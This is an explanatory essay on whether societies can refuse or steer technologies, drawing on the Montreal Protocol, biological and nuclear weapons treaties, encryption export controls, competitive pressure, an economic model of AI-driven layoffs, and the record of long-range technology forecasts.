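Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and useful chemicals for refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They also destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out CFCs, and every country has since ratified it. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch. Production for most uses was due to end worldwide by 2010. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world if current policies continue.

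Some manufacturers broke the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising for years. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China, which emitted about 7,000 tonnes more each year from 2014 to 2017 than it had from 2008 to 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that investigators on the ground then found widespread illegal production. According to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, emissions began to fall soon after the scientists went public.

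Violators of the ozone treaty operated for about five years before anyone exposed them, and future violators might go undetected for longer. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use to make other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, attribute part of the delay in recovery to continuing industrial emissions.

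The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans developing or stockpiling such weapons, had no comparable way to catch cheats. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. States gave up a cheap means of mass killing, but these weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The great powers also had nuclear weapons to deter their enemies.

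The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many foreign scientists believed them. Only in 1992 did President Boris Yeltsin admit that the military had caused the outbreak. No government openly keeps biological weapons today, so the treaty has at least made them disreputable. But it still has no inspectorate, and outsiders can't be sure how many governments have complied.

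### Nuclear weapons and encryption

Nuclear weapons immediately gave their owners a large military advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from this failure that rivals won't think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

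Later efforts to limit the spread of the bomb did better. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which ended without a weapon. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors check civilian nuclear plants. The United States has also pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all cheated on the treaty, but only North Korea got a bomb, which it tested in 2006, three years after leaving the treaty. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them.

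The United States had no such success in restricting encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each additional bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only products with keys of about 40 bits. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. American companies lost foreign sales, and their customers abroad got software with encryption that intelligence agencies could break.

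US limits on exporting encryption software failed because anyone could copy a program. After the programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption software PGP in 1991, other people posted it on the internet and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters later printed the code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers overseas scanned it. The government's alternative, a "Clipper Chip" that would have given officials a way to decrypt calls, attracted few buyers. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the limits.

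### Substitutes, speed and detection

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back nuclear power and cloning, but argue that restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well and costs little more, or when the advantage would take decades to arrive. They argue that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, but can't prevent its development. Their examples are nuclear weapons, encryption, the printing press and the industrial machinery that Britain tried to stop its manufacturers from exporting in the early nineteenth century.

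| Technology | Advantage forgone | Substitute | Could others see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Large for society, slow for the builder | Coal and gas | Yes, easily | Almost no new plants for 35 years; now weakening |
| Human cloning | Small and very slow | Other fertility treatments | Only if someone talked | No credible breach since 1997 |
| CFCs | Moderate and immediate | Other chemicals, after some development | Yes, after several years | Nearly complete phase-out, one large breach |
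| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | Open programmes ended; huge secret Soviet programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large and quick | An ally's protection, in part | Often, from plants and tests | Nine states have them; most programmes ended |
| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | None | Hardly ever | Controls collapsed within a decade |

Cloning and encryption fit the reply well. So does the recent history of American nuclear power, since restraint weakened once powerful customers urgently needed the electricity. The other three cases are harder to reconcile with it.

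The history of nuclear weapons supports Barnett and colleagues only on whether a technology will exist. One country was enough to create the bomb, but the historian Philip Zelikow, quoted in an essay in The Guardian, questions when, or even whether, anyone would have built it if the United States had not done so during the Second World War. It is hard to believe that nobody ever would have, since physicists in several countries understood the principle by 1940, but a long delay is plausible. Once the bomb existed, most governments that considered acquiring it decided against it. A world with nine nuclear powers is very different from one with forty, so people had an important choice even after the technology existed.

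The history of CFCs suggests that people can create the substitutes that make restraint easy. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. Similarly, an American promise of protection gave some allies part of the security that their own nuclear weapons would have provided. The availability of substitutes depends partly on politics, although Barnett and colleagues treat it as a fact about the technology.

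The reply from Barnett and colleagues implies that restraint should have been easy for biological weapons, which had substitutes and an uncertain military value. The Soviet Union cheated anyway, partly because it feared that the Americans were cheating too and neither side could check. CFC producers had a more immediate reason to cheat, but scientists in another country could detect the gas. Six cases are too few to separate the conditions properly, but this comparison suggests that detection matters independently of how tempting it is to cheat.

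The encryption controls also had a different purpose from the rest. The United States tried to keep strong encryption from others while continuing to use it, as Britain had tried to do with its machinery. Such failures show how hard it is for one country to keep a monopoly on knowledge. They are weaker evidence about coordinated choice, where every party restrains itself.

Drago objects that the whole position is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people refused can't have had a decisive advantage. That would be true if they judged the advantage only in hindsight, but they can judge it by what people expected at the time. In the 1970s the Nixon administration's energy plans called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States largely stopped building them and never had much more than a tenth of that number. American officials expected a great deal from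 nuclear power, but they didn't expect to lose a war or fall into poverty without it, so even this example doesn't refute the narrower claim about overwhelming advantages.

Whether a ban is good enough also depends on how much harm a single breach could do. In a 2002 paper discussed in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that an imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, while one breach could be fatal if the technology were a machine that copies itself in the wild. The ozone layer could continue to recover despite several years of illegal CFC-11 emissions. Korzekwa makes the same point about AI. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a ban that worked as well as the limits on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

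On most of these conditions AI looks more like encryption than like CFCs. Developers can copy a finished system as easily as other software, and Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. A reader who replied to Heninger's essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* pointed out that a company can train and deploy a system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later, much sooner than the builder of a reactor. Maas adds that past restraint often involved projects whose path to profitable use was long and uncertain, unlike AI's. The main difference from encryption is that training the most capable systems has required large facilities and specialised chips, which inspectors could look for. Inspection matters because, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues, almost any lasting restraint would require countries to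 verify one another's conduct.

### Changing the order instead of banning

A society that can't refuse a technology may still be able to change which technologies arrive before it or compete with it. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom called this differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. A government worried about engineered diseases could fund vaccines and sensors so that they are ready before many people can make a pathogen. It wouldn't have to suppress biology, and even a modest delay to the dangerous work would help.

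Drago's main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had no good competitor, and most buyers would have kept choosing them without intervention. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power for decades before either could compete on price. Making them competitive took less money than a single year's prices would suggest, because many technologies get cheaper at a fairly steady rate as total production grows. Solar panels have fallen in cost by roughly 20% with each doubling of production over the long run. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the original. Subsidies pay for the early, expensive doublings, and then the market can pay for the rest.

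The same process can work in reverse. Korzekwa writes that reactors were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, so nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave utilities another reason not to order reactors. Nielsen concludes that public sentiment and policy can radically change a technology's commercial potential.

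Drago overstates the share of electricity that renewables supply when he puts it at close to half. They supply about a third of the world's electricity and make up nearly half of its generating capacity. Fossil fuels remain in wide use, so the subsidies have created a competitor but not yet solved the original problem. His example still seriously weakens the claim that the path of technology is fixed. Buyers in the 2020s choose solar panels because they are cheap, as a determinist would expect, but the panels are cheap because earlier governments subsidized them when they were expensive.

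His other example, the race to the Moon, is less persuasive. The American government brought forward technologies that the market would not have paid for at the time, including integrated circuits, for which it was an early customer. But its aim was to beat the Soviet Union, so the programme shows a state directing competitive pressure towards a chosen goal rather than escaping that pressure.

Drago hopes that AI tools for workers could follow the same path as solar power. He argues that people who want to keep their jobs will form a huge market, and that so many customers would give developers faster feedback than a smaller number of companies would. He concedes that a large number of customers doesn't guarantee a large amount of spending. If automation reduces people's incomes, the market will shrink, so he thinks the investment has to come early. He was writing in 2025, when AI agents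 were much less reliable, so his claim that tools for human workers are more useful than full automation is weaker now.

It can also be hard to know which technologies to favour. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which seems purely defensive but could let a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom's paper listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom even recommended developing superintelligence early because he thought it would help people manage other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Few people who now worry about AI would call it a defensive technology. The supporters of solar power had an easier task because they could already measure the harm from coal and had decades to make solar cheaper.

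## How does competition produce outcomes that nobody chose?

Governments could subsidise solar power for decades because it cost them only a small share of their resources. A choice that leaves a society much poorer or weaker than its neighbours is harder to sustain. Allan Dafoe uses this difficulty to explain how the world can reach outcomes that few people wanted, in a theory of determinism he calls military-economic adaptationism.

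### How rivals narrow the options

Societies farm, build, govern and fight in different ways, and some of those ways produce more wealth or military force than others. A society with an advantage can support more people, buy more of what it needs and win more wars. Its neighbours either copy its methods or lose land and trade to it. As this repeats, most of the world adopts the advantageous methods, even if most people preferred the old ones. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalled the saying that technology merely opens a door, and replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

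Competitive pressure increases with the scale of what people attempt. A few friends can start a new style of art with their own time and money, but to spread it everywhere they need funding and must avoid strong opposition. A whole way of life has to support itself economically and eventually survive a hostile neighbour. Dafoe's thesis added the natural environment as a further test, since a society can beat every rival and still exhaust the resources it depends on.

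Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. They kept the samurai at the top of society, had little to do with foreigners, and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Dafoe goes too far when he says the Japanese lost the technology, because farmers kept muskets to protect their crops. But Japanese weapons did fall far behind Western ones. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and the new one sent people abroad to study Western industry. Japan had been able to keep to its choice for two centuries only because stronger countries had left it alone.

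The mechanism works only if societies differ, rivals can reach one another, and the differences have enough time to matter. The sea protected Japan for a long time, whereas a state on the Asian steppe would have felt the pressure much sooner. Peace also weakens the pressure. Britain doesn't base its housing policy on fear of a French invasion, and Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot. He adds that the world now has more of a shared culture, which probably leaves less variety for competition to act on, since it can only favour practices that someone has tried.

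Competition can still influence people who never fight or go bankrupt, because they anticipate it. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers reject a bad wing without crashing a plane. Anticipation helps explain how a threat of war can change policy in peacetime, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because leaders can misjudge what competition requires. For example, the factory owners' warning of 1844 proved wrong, since Britain dominated the world's cotton trade for decades after Parliament restricted factory hours. Japan is better evidence because its rulers ignored the pressure until foreign warships arrived.

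### Farming and the evolutionary future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The definition depends on what the dominant groups would have picked before the competition began, had they been able to decide. A compromise that gives each group part of what it wanted counts as a chosen future, and so does a world in which people deliberately use competition for some purpose, as in elections. An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad.

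Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations. Suppose, for illustration, that a valley could feed 50 hunter-gatherers or 1,000 farmers. The farmers would probably win a fight over the next valley even if each farmer was smaller and sicker than their opponents. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

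Early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen the switch to farming. Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because no one chose it. Stone Age people had no way to decide for the whole species.

Assadi presents conquest and displacement as a plausible but unsettled explanation of the evidence. People could also have drifted into farming without much fighting. A family that planted some grain after a bad season could feed more children, who could not all return to hunting on the same land. Nobody would have chosen this outcome either, but it would owe less to rivalry between communities and more to path dependence.

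People in rich countries today seem to have much more freedom than early farmers did. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, and that constitutions and religions can last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. But he gives two reasons to think this freedom may be temporary.

One is that modern people live far above subsistence, so they can afford practices that reduce their output. If a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing. Population growth could then bring people back to subsistence, where they could no longer afford to be inefficient. Falling birth rates are a good reason to doubt this for humans. The argument is stronger for digital minds, which Assadi thinks might become the world's main inhabitants, because their numbers could grow as fast as someone could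 build computers to run them.

Assadi's other reason is that technology has recently changed too fast for competition to spread the best-adapted institutions everywhere. An institution that suits one level of technology may reach only a few countries before new technology makes it obsolete. If technological change slows down, the best-adapted institutions will have time to spread to every country.

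This seems to conflict with the idea that faster competition leaves less room for choice. Both can be true if the room for choice depends on how many rounds of competition take place before the advantageous practice changes. AI could speed up both the competition and the changes, and it isn't clear which it would speed up more.

### Ten firms that all lose

Competition can also produce an unwanted result quickly, even when everyone involved understands what is happening. In a social dilemma, each party gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off if they all do it.

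Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers. A firm that automates gains 3, but its former workers buy less, which costs the ten firms 10 in total. They share that loss equally, so the firm that automated bears only 1 of it and comes out 2 ahead. Its choice looks like this:

| Other firms that automate | Result if this firm keeps its workers | Result if this firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
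| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Each of the ten firms is better off by 2 if it automates, whatever the other firms do. They therefore all automate, and each loses 7.

This problem is harder to solve than the lock-in in Arthur's model, where users who had moved together to the better technology would have no reason to go back. If the ten firms agreed to keep their workers, however, each would immediately have a reason to break the agreement.

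The result also depends on how many owners there are. If there were only three firms, each would bear a third of the loss of 10 from automating, which is more than the 3 it would gain, so none would automate. Similarly, someone who owned four of the ten firms would lose 4 across them each time one automated, so that owner would keep the workers in all four. The other six firms would still automate.

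### The AI Layoff Trap

In March 2026 Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas published a formal model of this dilemma, the AI Layoff Trap. The players are *N* identical firms in one industry, and each chooses what share of its tasks to automate, α. A task costs *w* if a worker does it and *c* if AI does it, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The worker who loses the task recovers a fraction η of the lost pay, perhaps from another job. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

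ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*.

The firms share sales equally, so the firm that automated loses only ℓ/*N*. The rest of the loss is an externality, a cost that falls on others. Firms also pay to integrate AI into their work, and this cost rises with the square of α at a rate set by *k*.

A firm goes on automating until the saving from one more task no longer covers the integration cost and the firm's own share of the lost sales. If the firms maximised their joint profit instead, they would count the whole loss:

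- acting separately, α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*
- acting jointly, α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*

Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is 1 per task, and AI costs 0.3 per task. Workers recover 30% of lost pay and spend half their income in the industry, and *k* is 1. Then *s* is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. Acting separately, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, but their combined profits would be highest at 35%. Firms gain from AI at both levels, but their gain at 65% is only about a quarter of their gain at 35%. Workers lose about 46% of their income instead of 25%. Anyone who cared about workers' incomes as well as profits would want even less automation than 35%.

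The ten-firm example is a special case of the model in which the wage is 10, AI costs 7, there are no integration costs, and workers spend everything in the industry and recover nothing.

Falk and Tsoukalas argue that bargaining can't solve the problem. A firm profits most by automating 65% of its tasks even if it is sure that the others will hold back, so a promise without a penalty changes nothing. If four of the seven firms formed a coalition to maximise their combined profit, they would automate 50% of their tasks. The other three would stay at 65%, and each coalition member would gain by leaving. Workers can bargain for severance pay, which makes automation less attractive to their own employer, but they have no stake in the sales that other firms lose.

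The model has only one period, so it can't show what firms would do if they dealt with one another for years. Falk and Tsoukalas say that repetition wouldn't help much, because automation is hard for rivals to observe and hard to reverse. That is plausible for an industry with thousands of firms. A handful of large firms that published their staff numbers might coordinate better, although competition authorities might treat their agreement as a cartel.

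With the same numbers, the model gives these results for various policies:

| Policy | Automation when firms act separately | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Workers recover 60% of lost pay | 67% | 50% |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income goes to everyone, employed or not, so it raises sales by the same amount whatever firms decide. A tax on profits takes the same percentage from every option, so the most profitable option stays the same. Sharing profits with workers returns some money to the industry, but workers spend part of it elsewhere. Helping workers recover their pay narrows the gap mainly because automation then does less damage. Only a tax on automation closes the gap completely, because it charges each firm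 for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. But the government would have to measure automation, and firms might move the work abroad to avoid the tax.

### Who spends the money that AI saves?

The trap depends on spending disappearing when workers lose their pay. Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research, quoted by Finviz, objected to a similar story from another research firm. He pointed out that production generates income, and that whoever receives it is likely to spend it. If AI makes firms more profitable, their owners can buy what the workers no longer can.

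Owners probably spend much less of it on consumption. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) combines data on who owns shares and how much those owners spend out of extra wealth. On that basis, an additional dollar of AI income that goes into the value of shares leads to only about 1.6 cents of consumption. Owners may invest much of the rest, which also creates demand, but for things like chips and data centres. MacDonell is right that the money doesn't vanish, but the trap requires only that it stop reaching the firms that the workers used to buy from.

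A more serious problem is that the model assumes each automated task takes income away from workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour, but rise in its main case, where AI and workers complement each other. Workers' share of total income falls even then, because output grows faster than wages. In the Layoff Trap itself, if laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and the externality would change sign. Each firm's automation would then bring its rivals more customers, and firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because laid-off workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

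The model also measures welfare in money, which leaves out much of the benefit of cheaper goods. Better AI widens the gap between what firms do and what would maximise their joint profit, but it also lets people buy more with each dollar. A worker who lost a fifth of his income would still be better off if prices fell by a third.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a universal basic income, disputes the result about that policy in Forward Future's *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs*. He argues that Falk and Tsoukalas defined a basic income as a fixed sum that changes nobody's behaviour, so it could not have affected automation in their model. He says a guaranteed income would let people retrain or wait for a better job, which would raise η. Falk and Tsoukalas do warn that their result doesn't cover every kind of basic income. Santens has identified a real gap, but he doesn't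 estimate how large the effect would be. His main evidence is that Alaska's annual payment to residents did not reduce overall employment, but AI had not displaced large numbers of workers there.

Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that customers don't care whether a person did the work. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, drop this assumption for services in which a person can check the work or adapt it to the customer. In these services, a firm that keeps its staff earns more from each additional customer, but it has to pay the staff even when business is slow. Whether the staff are worth their pay depends on the size of the market, which depends on how many people other firms employ.

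In Banerjee and Wang's main numerical example, if every firm keeps its staff, the market is worth 2.61 times a firm's payroll. Keeping people involved adds 15 cents of profit per dollar of that market, or about 39% of payroll. Automation would save 37.5% of payroll, so the firm keeps its staff. If all the other firms automate, the market shrinks to 2.38 times the original payroll. Human involvement then adds about 36% of payroll, which is less than automation would save, so the firm automates too.

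Either outcome can therefore sustain itself, and which one occurs may depend on what firms expect. A firm that thinks others are about to automate has a reason to do so first, so a confident forecast of automation could help bring it about. A government could move such a market away from automation with a temporary subsidy for firms that keep their staff, whereas the Layoff Trap calls for a tax that lasts as long as the externality does.

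However, expectations matter only in a narrow range. In this example, both outcomes are possible only if automation would displace between about 36% and 39% of staff. Below that range firms keep their staff, and above it they automate, whatever other firms do. Falling wages narrow the range further. Banerjee and Wang chose their numbers to illustrate the model, so the true range could be wider. But AI that works better without supervision would reduce the advantage of keeping people.

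### Must AI that replaces workers win?

Barnett and colleagues think every industry is heading toward this last possibility. They accept that AI will assist workers for a while because its abilities are limited, but they argue that AI that replaces workers will be far more competitive in the long run than AI that assists them. In cleaning, for example, someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners. A manufacturer could instead build a thousand robots and have them clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of virtually every job, and that any nation that refuses to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind.

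The argument is strong for work like cleaning, where customers care only about the result and output depends on how many people are available. If a robot can do such work well and cheaply, someone will probably sell it, and a firm that relies on human cleaners will struggle to match the robot's price. But Barnett and colleagues' argument requires this to be true of nearly all work, and requires every society to let price determine whether people or machines do it.

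Shared ownership could change how much firms automate in some industries. In the Layoff Trap, a single owner of all the firms would bear the whole loss of sales from layoffs, so it would automate only up to the level that maximised their combined profits. Santens proposes that public companies issue new shares worth about 1.5% of their stock each year to a national fund, which would pay dividends to everyone. If the fund never sold any, it would own about a quarter of each company after twenty years. With that stake, it might discourage automation that hurt its other holdings, but it would be just as likely to favour automation that raised total profits. Santens wants automation to go faster. Shared ownership is therefore a better answer to the fear that people will lose their incomes than to the claim that AI will take their jobs.

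Demand for human services is a more direct exception. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still watch human players. Santens expects "Made by Humans" to become a premium label, and where customers want a person, a robot can't replace one. This could preserve much of the work in teaching, care, performance and sport, but not all work, because few people care who processed their insurance claim, and customers who have lost their own wages may not be able to pay the premium.

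Law can protect human work even if customers would prefer a machine. A country can require human judges and nursery teachers at little risk, because no foreign rival can run its courts or look after its children. Requiring human programmers would be much harder, since customers could buy their software abroad. The Layoff Trap doesn't remove this difficulty. A tax on automation might leave a country's firms and workers better off, but a rival that automated fully could still produce more goods and weapons.

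Even so, a country could automate its factories, laboratories and army and keep people in many other jobs, such as teaching, without falling far behind. If AI could do everything else, the people in those jobs would have little else to produce, so the country would lose little output by employing them there. It would lose much more by keeping people in jobs where they delay the machines. For example, an official who has to approve every order from an automated factory could slow the whole factory down. Competition would therefore put the most pressure on jobs in which people supervise AI systems or make decisions for them.

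## How much can be forecast from what is feasible?

Barnett and colleagues predict that machines will take over nearly all work, reasoning from what machines could do and what firms would gain by using them. This is feasibility-based forecasting, which assumes that if a technology is possible and gives its users an advantage, someone will adopt it.

The method lets a forecaster ignore most historical details. Someone in the 1860s who knew that a wire could carry sound, and that merchants would pay to talk to distant customers, could have predicted the telephone without hearing of Bell or Gray.

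The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes Nick Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not stop. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom restricts the claim to important basic capabilities, so a failure to invent some useless device would not refute it.

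The conjecture's proviso excludes futures in which humanity dies out, civilisation collapses for good or a world government permanently ends research. The conjecture also has no deadline. A capability not obtained by the year 3000 might still arrive by 4000, so nothing that happens by a fixed date could refute it. And people can obtain a capability without using it, as they probably have with human cloning. The conjecture therefore supports the premise that a technology will become available, but a forecast of how people will live also has to predict what they will do with it.

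### A world of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson made an unusually thorough forecast of this kind in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He starts from a single technology, the brain emulation or "em". To make one, engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail, model how its cells process signals, and run the model on a computer so that it talks and works as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap within roughly a century, before any other kind of AI can replace most workers. He also assumes that ems compete in lightly regulated markets, and that they keep human personalities because nobody understands them well enough to redesign them much.

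Hanson then applies standard economics. If an excellent engineer earns $100 an hour and a computer that runs a copy of her costs $2 an hour, whoever makes a copy gains $98 an hour, so people keep making copies until the wage falls almost to $2. Employers would mostly copy the most productive people, so Hanson expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand humans or fewer. Factories can build computers much faster than parents can raise children, so the economy might double every month or so instead of every fifteen or twenty years. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a person, so it would experience that month as about eighty years. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living by working and would have to live on their investments.

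Given Hanson's assumptions, low wages follow from cheap copying almost regardless of what people or ems want. But if the law capped the number of copies of each person, skilled ems would stay scarce and could earn much more. Hanson could reply that a country without a cap would soon dwarf the others, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. The reply works if at least one country allows unlimited copying and the others can't stop it in the first few months. That depends on politics, and nobody can work it out from facts about brains and computers.

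Hanson's assumption about the order of inventions has been his least accurate. Developers have trained AI systems to do much skilled work, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Ems may still be feasible, but a firm that can already rent a capable AI system has less reason to pay for one. Some of Hanson's conclusions, such as rapid growth and wages near the cost of computing, might also hold for other kinds of AI that people can copy cheaply. His chapters on the friendships, religion and retirement of ems are much less likely to apply, because they depend on ems having human minds.

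### Four uncertain steps

A forecast can fail even if each step in it is likely. Suppose someone forecasts whether a technology will be in wide use by a certain date, and gives each step the following chance of success, assuming the steps above it have succeeded. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It is feasible by the date | 0.9 | 0.90 |
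| It is worth its cost | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Governments permit it | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| People adopt it widely | 0.6 | 0.26 |

Each step is more likely than not, but the technology has only about a one in four chance of being in wide use. A forecaster who considered only feasibility would have estimated that chance at 90%.

Multiplying the chances gives the right answer only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate the steps separately, and the result can then be wrong if a common cause affects several of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the next few decades bring intense rivalry between states. With rivalry, the chances that the technology is worth its cost, permitted and widely adopted are each 0.9. Without it, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, but the chance of wide use is now 66% with rivalry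 and 7% without it, or about 36% overall.

Success at one step can also make another less likely. A weapon that gives its owner an overwhelming advantage is well worth its cost to them, but that advantage may also lead other governments to try hard to ban it. If the forecaster has only separate estimates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 for the four steps, the chance of wide use could be anything from zero to 60%, depending on how the steps are related.

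A long horizon favours the determinist, because a society that wants to avoid a technology has to refuse it in every decade, and adopting it once may be enough to make it permanent. Suppose a society has a 26% chance of adopting a technology in each decade until it does so, and never gives it up afterwards. The chance that it will have adopted the technology is 78% after five decades and 95% after ten.

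This assumes that a decade of restraint does not make the next one easier. If the chance of adoption instead halves each decade, because the society develops substitutes and people get used to doing without the technology, the total chance never exceeds 44%, however long the society lasts. Human cloning may fit this pattern, since few people seem to want it more than they did in 1997, but American nuclear power does not, because the pressure to build reactors has returned.

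### What RAND's experts expected

In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, asked experts to make this kind of inference. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe sending four rounds of questionnaires to panels on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Eighty-two people took part, about half of them RAND staff or consultants.

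Gordon and Helmer first asked the science panel to list breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They then gave the panel 49 of the suggestions and asked how likely each was to be in use in various periods. The panel therefore had to forecast what would happen from a list of what was needed and feasible, and the 50 years are now over.

The experts anticipated organ transplants and something like the internet. But they also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, and fusion power and a human landing on Mars by 2000. They underestimated other changes. Bauman, in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, points out that they expected a world population of 8 billion in 2100, when it had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020.

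The failed forecasts went wrong at different steps. Fusion power was not feasible in time, because no engineer could build a reactor that produced electricity for sale. A small Moon base was probably feasible, given that American astronauts landed there six times between 1969 and 1972, but the government decided it wasn't worth the money.

The experts found it harder to predict what people would do than what people would be able to do. The population panel largely agreed on when better birth control would become available, but disagreed much more about how widely people would accept it. The weapons panel gave one date for each new weapon under normal funding and another under a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, a crash programme would have cut the expected wait by at least half. When the panel had to give a single date, which meant guessing whether the government would launch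 such a programme, its forecasts became about 30% less precise.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) scored the RAND study and 15 other documents that made forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins could check 435 forecasts. A forecast usually counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event that experts predicted in 1964 for 1984 had to happen between 1978 and 1990.

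| Forecasts | Checked | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| The economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |
| All subjects, from numerical trends | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| All subjects, RAND study | 61 | 11 | 18% |

Nearly two-thirds of the technology forecasts failed, as did about four-fifths of RAND's. (Mullins gives RAND's success rate as 16.4%, but 11 out of 61 is 18%.) Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method did better than that. But Mullins misread the test, which could show that a method was worse than guessing but not that it was better. Forecasts from expert opinion, nearly all RAND's, succeeded 17% of the time after Mullins removed the outliers, so there is no evidence that they beat guessing.

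Mullins also found that forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead did as well as ten-year forecasts. But the scoring rule allowed a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three, so the result doesn't show that the distant future is as easy to predict as the near future.

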